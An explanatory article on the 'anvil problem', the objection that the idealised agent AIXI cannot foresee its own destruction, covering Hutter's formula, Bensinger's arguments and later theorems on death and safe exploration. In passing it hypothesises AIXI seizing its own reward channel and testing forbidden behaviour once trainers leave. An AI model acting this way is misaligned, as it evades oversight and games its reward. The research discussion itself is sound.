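# The anvil problem: can AIXI foresee its own destruction?

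## What AIXI is and how the anvil objection arises

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to describe what a perfectly intelligent agent with unlimited computing power would do in a world it knows nothing about. The anvil problem is an objection to that definition, which treats the agent's thinking as happening outside the world it acts on. Critics argue that an AIXI with a physical body would therefore fail to understand what could destroy it, and might drop an anvil on its own head as an experiment.

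### How AIXI chooses an action

In Hutter's setting, an agent and an environment take turns. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of chess, where the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can up to some final cycle *m*.

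AIXI does not know how its environment works, so it uses computer programs as hypotheses. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. AIXI considers every program and weights each one by its length before any evidence comes in. A program of *n* bits gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus *n*, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Ten extra bits therefore cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand. This weighting is called the Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of prediction behind it in the 1960s. It combines Ockham's preference for simple hypotheses with a rule that Hutter credits to Epicurus, to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence.

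Learning requires no further machinery. When a program predicts a percept that does not arrive, AIXI discards the program, and the survivors keep their relative weights. The whole agent then fits on one line. In cycle *k* it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

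The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and ℓ(*q*) is the length of program *q* in bits. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, print exactly the observations and rewards listed. The result measures how plausible that course of events is. The expression in square brackets is the total reward from the present cycle to the end. The alternating "max" and "sum" signs describe how AIXI plans. For the final cycle, AIXI averages the total reward over the possible percepts and picks the action with the highest average. It then does the same for the cycle before, assuming it will choose the best action in the final one, and works back to the present in this way.

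A toy case shows the parts at work. Suppose that the agent faces two levers, that it has two cycles to live, and that only three programs are in the running:

- Program A has 3 bits and a weight of 1/8. The left lever always pays 1 and the right lever pays nothing.
- Program B has 4 bits and a weight of 1/16. The right lever always pays 1 and the left lever pays nothing.
- Program C has 6 bits and a weight of 1/64. The left lever pays nothing on its first pull and 3 on its second, and the right lever pays nothing.

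AIXI pulls the left lever first, since A is the simplest program and one pull will test it. The reward is 0, which eliminates A, since A predicted 1, and leaves B and C with odds of four to one. The expected reward is now 4/5 × 1 = 0.8 for the right lever and 1/5 × 3 = 0.6 for the left, so AIXI pulls the right one. If C had predicted a reward of 5, the left lever would have been worth 1.0, and AIXI would have pulled it even though it considered a reward of 0 four times as likely. A hypothesis that AIXI considers improbable can still determine its action if the predicted reward is large enough, and the anvil objection relies on this feature.

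No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, also constructed a computable variant called AIXItl. In each cycle, AIXItl runs decision programs of at most *l* bits for at most *t* steps each. It considers only programs proven never to overestimate their future reward, and follows the one with the highest estimate. Its computing time per cycle is on the order of *t* · 2ˡ, which is far too long in practice but finite, so an AIXItl agent could in principle be a physical machine.

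### The boundary inside the formula

The environment appears in the formula only as the program *q*, which can only receive actions and print percepts. The "max" operators are outside *q*. When AIXI evaluates an action, it assumes that the same maximisation will run on a complete and accurate history in every later cycle up to *m*. No program *q*, however long, can represent the maximisation halting five cycles from now or running on a scrambled memory, because *q* does not produce the actions.

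In the lever game, a program could describe a right lever that smashes the camera, after which every image is black, or a lever that permanently jams both levers. But it could not describe a lever that makes the agent worse at choosing.

In 2003, Hutter depicted the agent and its environment as two machines that pass actions and percepts to each other on shared tapes but keep "mutually inaccessible work tapes". Such an agent is usually called Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept the label and compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but never supposes that the game is computing him. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that agents separated from their environment in this way have no need to reason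 about themselves or their internal parts. A robot does need to, because its memory and processor are objects in its environment, and an anvil can land on them.

### Yudkowsky's comment

The first known statement of the objection is a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on his blog post "Qualitatively Confused", now on the forum LessWrong. Fox's wiki entry *Anvil Problem* dates the comment to 15 March 2008. Another reader had written that with enough computing time, one could build a working AI out of AIXItl. Yudkowsky disagreed, writing that both AIXI and AIXItl would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens", because neither can conceive of an outside event that changes the structure of its own computations. He added that AIXI could not grasp the concept of drugs, let alone suicide.

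The phrase "just to see what happens" can mislead, because AIXI does not experiment for its own sake. Its action rule selects an action only when the expected reward is higher than for the alternatives, and Yudkowsky himself explained that AIXI would be testing some hypothesis under which the blow brings reward. The anvil is then like the lever in program C. AIXI would use it only if the programs that predict a large reward after the blow outweighed those that predict a loss, with each program's predicted reward multiplied by its weight. Yudkowsky did not show that they would. His comment identifies something that AIXI leaves out of its calculations, but it does not establish that AIXI will eventually destroy itself.

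He also said in passing that the mathematics of AIXI assumes the agent will always have a chance to recover what it loses. The formula doesn't assume this. Its sum includes programs in which one bad move loses everything, and AIXI takes them into account when it plans. The assumption does matter for any theorem guaranteeing that the agent will do well in its actual environment.

Hutter showed, with a pair of environments he called HeavenHell, that no agent can be guaranteed to do well in every environment. In both, the agent's first action determines whether every later reward is 1 or 0, but the action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. Any first action therefore forfeits all future reward in one of the two. Hutter went on to look for narrower classes of environments in which guarantees are possible, and for less demanding standards. One of these standards counts the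 wrong action in HeavenHell as a single error, because the agent had too little information to choose better, so an agent that ruins itself in the first cycle is still rated as nearly free of error.

Without any such restriction, AIXI is still optimal on average. No other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments under the Solomonoff weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states explicitly that this does not mean the highest reward in each environment, so an AIXI that died early in our world would not contradict the theorem. Yudkowsky's remark therefore holds if it is amended to say that the proofs of AIXI's optimality do not rule out a fatal mistake.

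### Bensinger's scenario

Rob Bensinger developed the comment into a full argument in 2014, in a LessWrong post titled "Solomonoff Cartesianism" and a sequel in dialogue form, *The Problem with AIXI*. In a scenario meant to favor AIXI, its builders find a portal to a universe with unlimited computing power, which lets them run AIXI exactly. They reward it for scientific exploration, and it becomes better at science than any human. When they trust it enough to let it design its own experiments, it drops an anvil on its head to find out what will happen.

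Bensinger calls AIXI's flaw "immortalism". When AIXI predicts what follows the blow, it compares the probabilities of various further percepts, and having no percept is not among the options. What it expects to see depends on its past. *The Problem with AIXI* suggests that an AIXI that had spent its lifetime seeing images of a laboratory would probably expect to see more of the laboratory, while one that had noticed grit on its camera lens might expect smashing the camera to improve the view. The portal is meant to rule out the reply that AIXI goes wrong only because nobody can compute it, since in the story somebody can and the anvil still falls.

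He says the same Cartesian design would also lead AIXI to seize control of its own reward channel if it could, and to place no value on upgrading the hardware it runs on.

Bensinger's scenario has the same gap as Yudkowsky's comment. He assumes that the experiment looks worthwhile to AIXI without deriving this from the weights. A reward for exploration makes the assumption more natural, since such a reward favours novel and dramatic events, but an AIXI that had seen anvils flatten other equipment might well predict a poor return.

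### Three claims in one objection

The story of the anvil runs together three claims that call for different kinds of evidence.

One claim is that AIXI cannot expect its percepts to stop. The formula above supports this claim about what AIXI's hypotheses can predict. Its last sum includes only programs that print percepts all the way to cycle *m*, so a program that stops printing earlier contributes nothing. But AIXI can be formulated in other ways. Wyeth and Hutter use semimeasures, which are probability assignments whose total may be less than 1, because an interaction may end at a finite time.

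A separate claim is that AIXI cannot represent damage to its own computation. A blow to the head need not destroy the agent. It may leave the camera running and wipe half the memory, or leave the memory intact and make the agent pick its worst option from then on. Yudkowsky's pairing of drugs with suicide already implied this distinction, since a drugged agent still receives percepts. The problem here comes from the "max" signs in AIXI's equation, and changing what the programs can print will not remove it. Bensinger imagines an AIXItl with a scanner that reads out the state of its own transistors. He argues that it might learn to forecast the scanner's output perfectly but would still assume that its future actions will come from updating on its present memories.

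The remaining claim is that experience will not supply the evidence to correct AIXI in time. Hutter raised a version of this claim in 2003, five years before Yudkowsky's comment. He wrote that a robot that earns less reward as its parts wear out has an incentive to maintain itself, but that some failures give no warning. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is almost flat and then stop, with zero reward from then on and no opportunity to learn about charging. He concluded that an autonomous robot cannot start from scratch and must have some built-in ability to survive. In 2012 he still listed it as an open question whether an agent can learn self-preservation or needs part of it from birth. This difficulty does not depend on the Cartesian boundary, because any agent that begins in ignorance would face it, even one that knew its mind was a physical object.

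An agent's behaviour can also fit one claim but not another. Hutter guessed that an AIXI robot raised to believe in heaven would probably kill itself, and that one raised to believe in hell would not. Neither robot expects its percepts to stop, but the one that believes in hell avoids the anvil. A robot that fully understood death could still be unprepared for its first flat battery.

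## Can AIXI expect its observations to end?

Bensinger gives two reasons for his charge of immortalism. The first is that AIXI considers only programs that print percepts forever. The second is that even if its designers added programs that halt, AIXI would give them little weight, because a program that halts after the anvil falls is longer than one that continues.

### Attempts to add death to AIXI

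In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger argues with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI who proposes one repair after another. Xia first points out that AIXI cares about nothing after its horizon, the final cycle *m*, which Xia considers as good as being dead. Bensinger replies that the programmer chooses *m* in advance, while a disaster can come at any time before it. An AIXI with a horizon of a million cycles would still expect rewards in cycle 501 even if an anvil crushed it in cycle 500.

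Xia next suggests that the programmer delete every hypothesis in which rewards above the minimum continue after percepts that signal imminent death, and then rescale the rest. Bensinger answers that nobody could write such a rule. Deleting all rewards after a particular clock tick would be simple but useless. A useful rule would require someone to list in advance every sequence of camera images that might come just before the robot's destruction.

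A third repair lets programs that normally print 0s and 1s also print a 2, meaning DEATH. The designers would delete any hypothesis in which something other than a 2 follows a 2. Xia points out that programs that halt would serve the same purpose. Bensinger doesn't deny that AIXI could then represent an end to its observations, but he argues that it would hardly ever expect one.

### Which program is shorter?

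One program reproduces all of AIXI's percepts so far and predicts more of the same after the anvil. A second program is identical except for an added instruction to halt when the anvil fills the camera image. If that instruction makes it 10 bits longer, the prior odds of the halting program against the original are 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 to 1024. The two programs predict the same percepts before the anvil, so the odds are still 1 to 1024 after a million cycles. Their predictions differ only once the anvil arrives, and if the halting program is right, AIXI will receive no further percepts from which to learn this.

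At these odds, death barely affects AIXI's choice. Suppose that the rest of its life is worth 1000 units of reward, and that the program that carries on predicts 1 extra unit for dropping the anvil. If these are the only two programs left, AIXI values dropping the anvil at 1001 × 1024/1025, or about 1000.02, and leaving it alone at 1000, so it drops the anvil. It would leave the anvil alone if the extra reward were only 0.9 units.

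Xia objects that an endless blank can be a simple prediction. After the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, one of AIXI's leading hypotheses should be 2 followed by zeros forever. Bensinger replies that an ending is not just another number, so for a Cartesian agent, predicting one is like predicting that the word PINEAPPLE will follow a run of numbers. He adds that AIXI's real history will be a complicated set of memories in which every run of zeros was eventually followed by a 1. He compares expecting the anvil to bring permanent zeros to being burned repeatedly by a toaster and concluding that making toast will end the universe.

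The toaster comparison underrates AIXI. Toast has no connection to the existence of the universe, but a robot can learn that its camera image goes dark when something blocks the lens. A program that models the camera could then predict darkness after the blow without a special rule about death.

The same point casts doubt on the 10 bits. They are a reasonable price when a programmer bolts an ending onto a program that would otherwise continue. But AIXI's best hypothesis may be a program that simulates a physical world and then reads the percepts off it, for example by copying the contents of one memory register in the robot. What such a program prints after the anvil has flattened the register depends on the reading rule:

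- If the rule is to find the register and copy it, the search may run forever and the program prints nothing more. It needs no halting instruction.
- If the rule is to copy whatever matter is in that place, the program prints noise.
- If the program is to keep printing views of the laboratory, it needs a way to produce images without a camera, which is likely to cost extra bits.

Readers argued over this in the comments below the dialogue. One held that programs in which AIXI's experience outlasts its hardware must exempt that hardware from the ordinary laws of their world, which makes them longer. Another replied that every program AIXI takes seriously has to single out the hardware anyway, because that is where the percepts come from. Both points can be true, since all the programs need code to locate the hardware, but only some need extra code for an exception when it breaks. A commenter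 in a separate discussion, *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*, similarly said that a hypothesis that picks out a person who is still alive after time *t* is penalized for having to specify *t*.

Bensinger claims that for every physically realistic program, there are simpler ones that match the same record and then make unrealistic predictions. He doesn't prove this, and whether it is true may depend on the universal computer *U*, which determines how many bits each instruction takes. His second step is therefore a conjecture about program lengths, though a plausible one for an AIXI that knows little about its own hardware.

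### Programs that fall silent

Three AIXI researchers commented on Bensinger's posts, and he published their remarks anonymously. One of them rejected the first step, writing that standard AIXI necessarily includes programs with finite output, because some programs halt and others loop forever without printing anything more. These programs can be interpreted as a belief in death. The specialist put the prior probability of dying at time *t* at about 2 to the power of minus *K*(*t*), where *K*(*t*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number *t*. A patternless number around a million takes roughly 20 bits, which gives a probability of about one in a million. The number 1,048,576 is 2²⁰ and has a much shorter description, so AIXI initially assigns a higher probability to dying at that time, based on the number's simplicity rather than any physical danger. The specialist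 guessed that the right experience could bring the probability of death arbitrarily close to 1, and thought the question worth a formal proof or disproof.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) explain in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the halting problem prevents designers from simply removing these programs, since no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will go on printing. AIXI's mixture of hypotheses is therefore a semimeasure, meaning its probabilities can sum to less than 1.

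AIXI's formula leaves out programs that stop producing output before cycle *m*, but the omission can still affect which action AIXI chooses, because the formula never rescales the remaining weights. If an action makes a program stop, the total for that action loses the program's weight. As long as no reward is negative, this can lower the action's value but never raise it. The formula also leaves out the rewards that the program printed before it stopped. Martin and colleagues use a version that counts every reward up to the end.

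They call the shortfall semimeasure loss. For an environment ν, a history *h* and an action *a*, it is

$$L_\nu(h a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h a)$$

where the sum runs over every possible next percept *e*. If an environment gives a bright image a probability of 0.6 and a dark one 0.3, the loss is 0.1. Martin and colleagues interpret this as a 10% chance of death. An agent in this theory is a rule that turns histories into actions, and when no percept arrives, there is no new history for the rule to work on.

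Another of the anonymous specialists had written that there is no real distinction between receiving no more observations and receiving a fixed observation, such as "black", with a fixed reward. Martin and colleagues proved a precise version of this. They took an environment with some semimeasure loss and added a "death percept" with a reward of 0. Its probability equals the loss, and once it arrives it repeats forever, whatever the agent does. Every policy has the same expected reward in the new environment as in the old one, because the death percept only adds terms that are multiplied by zero.

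This result refutes Bensinger's first step for standard AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses include endings, which have a value of 0, even though the agent's definition never refers to death. Xia's extra symbol is unnecessary, and the difference between PINEAPPLE and endless zeros doesn't affect what AIXI does if both have the same probability. But the theorem doesn't establish how probable AIXI will consider an ending, so it doesn't refute the second step.

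### When an agent prefers to die

A value of 0 can be good or bad, depending on the alternatives. Martin and colleagues studied this using AIμ, an agent that chooses like AIXI but knows its true environment from the beginning. They proved that if rewards are non-negative, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death, and if rewards are negative, it always takes such an action when one is available. The proofs assume that at least one available action has a value other than zero.

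Suppose that ten steps remain and AIμ has two actions. One keeps it alive with a reward of 0.5 per step, and the other kills it at once. Living is worth 5 and dying is worth 0, so AIμ lives. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −0.5 per step, or −5 in total, while dying is still worth 0, so AIμ kills itself.

Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change the agent's choice, because it lowers the value of every option equally. Here it lowers the value of living by 10 but doesn't change the value of dying. The designer could restore the original choice by adding an explicit death state with a reward of −1 per step, which would make dying worth −10. Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of rewards determines how strongly the agent tries to preserve itself. They tentatively suggest giving an agent negative rewards as a safeguard, so that it destroys itself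 once it is competent enough.

These theorems weaken the claim that such agents cannot rank death as bad. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome ranks lower than death. If rewards are negative, an AIXI might drop the anvil because it expected its percepts to stop, which is the opposite of immortalism. But AIμ already knows what the anvil will do, so a theorem about AIμ cannot answer Bensinger's complaint that AIXI would not foresee it.

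### What AIXI learns from surviving

AIXI has to estimate its chance of death from experience that contains no deaths. Martin and colleagues compared AIXI's belief in a risky environment with its belief in a safe version, which keeps the relative probabilities of the percepts but scales them up to sum to 1. They proved that the odds of the risky environment against the safe one never rise, and that they fall whenever AIXI survives a step that could have killed it.

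Suppose AIXI starts with equal belief in two environments that are identical except that one kills the agent with probability 0.1 at every step. Each step that AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9. Only dying would be evidence for the risky environment, and AIXI cannot learn from its own death. After 50 steps the odds are about 1 to 194, and AIXI estimates its chance of dying at the next step at about 1 in 2000. If it is in the risky environment, the true chance is still 1 in 10. Very few agents would survive that long there, but any that did would be almost certain they were safe.

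Martin and colleagues extended this to AIXI's full mixture of hypotheses. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero along whatever sequence of actions it actually takes. This limits the anonymous specialist's guess, because experience may raise the estimate for a while but cannot keep it high forever along that sequence.

The result strengthens Bensinger's case in one respect. In the example with 10 extra bits, the evidence didn't change the odds of the halting program, but if AIXI has survived real danger, the evidence lowers them.

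The effect does not extend to actions that AIXI has never taken. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with two actions, one always safe and the other, like jumping off a cliff, certain to kill. As long as AIXI chooses the safe action, this environment and a rival in which both actions are safe predict the same percepts, so their relative odds don't change. AIXI becomes sure that it will go on living but may still believe that a jump would kill it. It would become confident that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them.

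An anvil that has never fallen on AIXI is a case of this kind. AIXI's uneventful life has not lowered the probability of death it initially attached to the blow. Martin and colleagues say that AIXI will never jump off the cliff, but their theorem on avoiding certain death guarantees this only for AIμ. AIXI's choice again depends on the weight of any programs that predict a large reward at the bottom, which their theorems do not settle.

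### Silence as ignorance

All of these theorems take a missing percept to mean death. Wyeth and Hutter question this in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A program may stop printing because it is stuck in a calculation, which may have nothing to do with the robot's fate. They know of no strong arguments that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death, and Wyeth writes in a summary of the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, that the death interpretation has not been "sufficiently justified".

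Wyeth and Hutter propose that the loss could instead represent ignorance. When a program stops producing output, it has failed to make a prediction, and AIXI has no basis for dividing up the missing probability. In the example with the two images, the spare 0.1 could belong to the bright image, the dark image or any split between them. AIXI's beliefs then form a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. To choose an action, they use the Choquet integral, a generalized average that in this setting equals the expected reward under the least favorable distribution in the set. The agent picks the action for which this value is highest.

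If rewards are non-negative and can be 0, the two readings agree in practice, because the worst thing that can follow a silence is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. For other sets of rewards, the readings differ. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 at every step, so no outcome is worse for the agent than silence, and the AIμ that killed itself to escape −0.5 per step would choose to live.

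The readings can also diverge in the opposite direction. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. If silence means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If silence means ignorance, the worst continuation still yields 1 per step, because no lower reward exists. The value *v* of always choosing action 2 then satisfies *v* = ½(1 + *v*/2) + ½, which gives 4/3, so the agent chooses action 2.

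Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. They also define a version of AIXI in which the designer can assign any value, within some mathematical limits, to a history that ends, so death need not be worth exactly 0.

Another option is to rescale the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. This is called Solomonoff normalization, and Wyeth and Hutter give the formula in their paper on embeddedness. The images with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 would then have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. An AIXI that used normalized probabilities would never expect its percepts to stop, so Bensinger's first step would be true of it. It could still expect a black image and a reward of 0 forever, and if rewards are never negative, that would be enough reason to leave the anvil alone.

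## Can AIXI learn to protect its body?

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia argues that AIXI could protect its body without having correct beliefs about it. Its trainers would only have to teach it which situations lead to low reward.

### Training with rewards and punishments

Hutter suggested that a human could watch the agent and press a button to reward it. Xia would have the human lower the reward slightly as AIXI lifts the anvil above its head, and raise it for every step away from the rim of a volcano. The trainers could also make small, safe changes to the hardware, such as holding a magnet to a fuse and letting AIXI see its right arm slow down. Xia expects AIXI would eventually know which hardware changes have which effects.

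Bensinger replies that some jobs don't allow such training. Trainers can punish a cancer-research robot whenever it goes near a cliff, but a mountain-rescue robot has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal. Training AIXI not to tamper with its memory also fails if the tampering erases the lesson. Xia answers that AIXI is extremely good at generalizing, so if it has been punished for getting near each of eight deadly things, it will expect the same for the ninth.

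Bensinger accepts this but says that AIXI would be learning what its trainers consider deadly. If a threat is so exotic that the trainers would overlook it, AIXI may correctly predict that it won't be punished, and ignore the threat. It will also learn that punishments come only when a hand is near the button. Once the trainers have gone home, AIXI has a reason to test whether approaching the cliff edge still brings punishment, and will find that it doesn't.

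He also worries that AIXI might accept a small punishment for the chance of a large reward. Suppose that AIXI has 1000 steps left and receives a reward of 0.5 per step, out of a maximum of 1. It has learned in training that going over the cliff brings a punishment of 10 units, after which life continues as before. But it also assigns probability *p* to a program that gives the maximum reward at every step once AIXI goes over the cliff. Jumping is worth 1000*p* + 490(1 − *p*) and staying is worth 500, so AIXI jumps if *p* is above 1/51. If it expected a punishment of 1000 units, it would jump only if *p* were above 2/3.

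Bensinger and Xia agree that the punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still get. Bensinger warns that avoiding such a large punishment might then dominate everything AIXI does. The trainers would also be betting that they could trick a superb predictor into expecting a punishment that would never come.

Xia's most elaborate proposal is to start AIXI in a simulated hell. AIXI would remember awful experiences from before it had a body, and would expect to return to them if the body were destroyed. Bensinger says this can fail in two ways. If the fear is too strong for AIXI ever to test, it may spread to harmless activities. If AIXI does test it, AIXI may conclude that humans kept it in an unpleasant simulation for a while, without learning anything about anvils.

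These replies are convincing where the trainers are the only source of evidence, but a robot can also see that it achieves less when its motor is broken. Bensinger suggests that AIXI might still expect to move objects telepathically once its clumsy body was destroyed, much as some people think that brain damage impairs the mind but death frees it. One commenter objected that people hold such beliefs far more confidently than the evidence allows, and that AIXI should weigh the evidence better.

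### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The commenter V_V argued that the anvil, like the flat battery in Hutter's example, is a danger to any agent that learns by trial and error. Such an agent is safe only if its environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, V_V suggested that humans cope through innate knowledge and tutoring, and that AIXI could do the same. Another commenter wrote that their own children would have been maimed or killed long ago without their parents watching over them.

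Bensinger agreed that understanding one's own physical nature is not enough for safety. But he distinguished mistakes caused by too little data from mistakes caused by a bad prior. A newborn that drops an anvil on itself has never seen what anvils do. He claimed that AIXI would still be prone to the mistake after any amount of experience. He conceded that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI "eventually arrives at" a conception of death.

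A theorem supports V_V's argument. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to perform optimally in the long run in every computable environment. For a "strongly" asymptotically optimal agent, the gap between the reward it can expect and the most that any agent could expect from the same position shrinks to zero. This is a modest standard, because an agent that has fallen into a trap can meet it by getting as much reward as is still possible there.

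The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. The agent is therefore either destroyed or ends up with no recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, and point out that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction.

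The proof relies on such an agent having to try everything. Suppose it has jumped off a ledge nine times and will never jump again. Some computable environment matches the true one so far but gives maximal reward forever after the tenth jump. The agent must perform well in that environment too, and can rule it out only by jumping a tenth time. The same argument applies after the tenth jump and every later one. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is less than 1%, and its chance of surviving an endless series is zero.

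Cohen and colleagues apply this result to three agents. The first, based on Thompson sampling, repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to how strongly it believes each one, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. The other two, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to learn enough from exploring. Only Inq meets the strong standard. The Thompson sampling agent and BayesExp meet a weaker one, which requires only the average gap to vanish, and a slightly weaker version of the theorem applies to them.

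AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not cover it. It may decide that exploring is no longer worth the risk, as in an example from the paper. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 1/2 is worth 0.5. At the first step, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from never exploring. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying.

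AIXI is therefore less reckless than the agents in the theorem, since it doesn't jump just because it hasn't ruled out a reward. But its caution depends on its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that an unlucky choice of the universal computer *U* can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, so its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs help.

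### Learning from the destruction of other machines

Bensinger points out that he can learn what death, brain damage and drugs would do to him by watching what they do to other people, because he considers himself one of them. He argues that AIXI cannot do this. AIXI is uncomputable, so it is not among its own hypotheses, and AIXItl is too large to be among the programs it considers.

In reply, a commenter called itaibn0 described an AIXI that controls several machines in different cities, all sharing their data. Whenever one is destroyed, AIXI stops receiving images from that city and can no longer act there. From such losses, it could work out what losing all the machines would mean. Another commenter asked why AIXI would mind, since no longer receiving images from a city is just another observation. The answer was that AIXI would mind if it achieved less without the machine, and that otherwise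 even an agent that fully understood its physical nature would have no reason to mind.

This example shows that AIXI could learn to avoid losing its last machine just by extending a pattern in its percepts, without recognizing any of the machines as itself. But the example doesn't cover damage that changes how AIXI thinks, and itaibn0 offered it only as an answer about death.

Another commenter, matheist, imagined several AIXItl agents in a room with cameras and mirrors, where they could notice how alike they are. One objection was that an agent that sees its twin destroyed still receives percepts, so it learns nothing about its own percepts ending. In reply, matheist gave each agent a cable that carries the others' observations and rewards. If an anvil hits one of them, the rest read garbage from its cable. The simplest program that fits the data might treat every machine alike, and would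 then predict garbage for any agent under an anvil.

The cable is a good answer to the objection because the evidence is now about what happens to an agent's percepts. The agents are still too large to simulate one another in full, but they don't need to do so to predict that a crushed machine sends garbage.

A commenter called dankane suggested a test AIXI could run if it found a computer whose outputs always matched its own choices. It could make a trivial change to the computer and see whether its choices still had their usual effects. Bensinger thought this reasonable, but said that AIXI would regard the computer as a tool, like a shovel, and would be less careful with it than with something it considered to be itself. dankane answered that if all of AIXI's influence on the world passes through this tool, AIXI has enough reason to be careful with it. Whether AIXI can discover this depends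 on what it remembers when tampering changes one of its actions.

### What AIXI learns from an electrode

One of the anonymous specialists who replied to Bensinger saw no difficulty here. Suppose that after cycle 718, a fault turns one action into another. AIXI believes it told its left arm to move but sees its right arm move. An environment in which that action moves the right arm is computable, so AIXI already has a hypothesis for it. If the fault follows no computable rule, no computable agent could fully understand it either.

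V_V described a more drastic case. A program can ignore everything AIXI does after a certain action and hand control to a subroutine, which could represent the damaged robot. AIXI can therefore represent a world in which its choices no longer have any effect and a worse decision-maker acts in its place, even though it cannot represent its own decision-making getting worse.

Both arguments assume that AIXI's history contains the actions it chose. Cole Wyeth, who had long disagreed with Hutter about whether AIXI would drop the anvil, found that they had been making different assumptions about this. Defining AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward determines its behavior only for histories that this policy could produce. A history containing an action AIXI would not have chosen is called off-policy, and someone has to decide how AIXI should respond to it.

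The usual extension and the one-line formula for AIXI both take the recorded actions as given. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller after watching a clumsy friend play a video game. The friend's bad moves don't show whether the controller is faulty. In Wyeth's variant, AIXI ignores the recorded actions. It goes through its remembered percepts from the beginning, recalculates which action it would have chosen at each step, and uses those actions in its history.

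Suppose a robot chooses "left" 100 times. Moving its arm left gives a reward of 1, and moving it right gives none. On five of those steps, a lamp lights up and an electrode changes "left" to "right" before the command reaches the arm.

| | 95 steps with the lamp off | 5 steps with the lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot sees | arm moves left, reward 1 | arm moves right, reward 0 |
| Action in the usual history | left | right |
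| Action in the recalculated history | left | left |

The usual history records each altered action as though AIXI had chosen it, so the arm always appears to move as commanded. The rule that "left" moves it left and "right" moves it right fits all 100 steps, and AIXI has no reason to suspect the electrode. It will expect "left" to work the next time the lamp is on, and further trials will not correct this expectation because they are recorded the same way.

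In the recalculated history, the arm disobeyed five times, which refutes the simple rule. If the arm instead fails at random 5% of the time, the observed sequence has a probability of 0.95⁹⁵ × 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 420 million. A program in which the arm disobeys exactly when the lamp is on predicts the sequence with certainty. AIXI will therefore prefer the lamp program even if it is 28 bits longer.

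Both versions could learn from Xia's magnet, since it slows the arm without changing the recorded action. The electrode is a harder test because it changes the action itself.

### From electrodes to anvils

Wyeth proved that the variant copes with such tampering as well as AIXI would if the tampering were one of the rules of its environment. Let *μ* be the environment, and let *f* be a rule that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the action that the agent chose and the history. Let *μ*_f be an environment that first alters the agent's action according to *f* and then responds as *μ* would. The theorem implies that

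$$V_{\mu}^{\,f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}$$

Here *V* is the expected total reward, π_AIXI is AIXI, and π_off is the variant that recalculates its past choices. The left side is the variant's expected total reward in *μ* when *f* corrupts its actions. The right side is AIXI's expected total reward in *μ*_f when nothing interferes with it.

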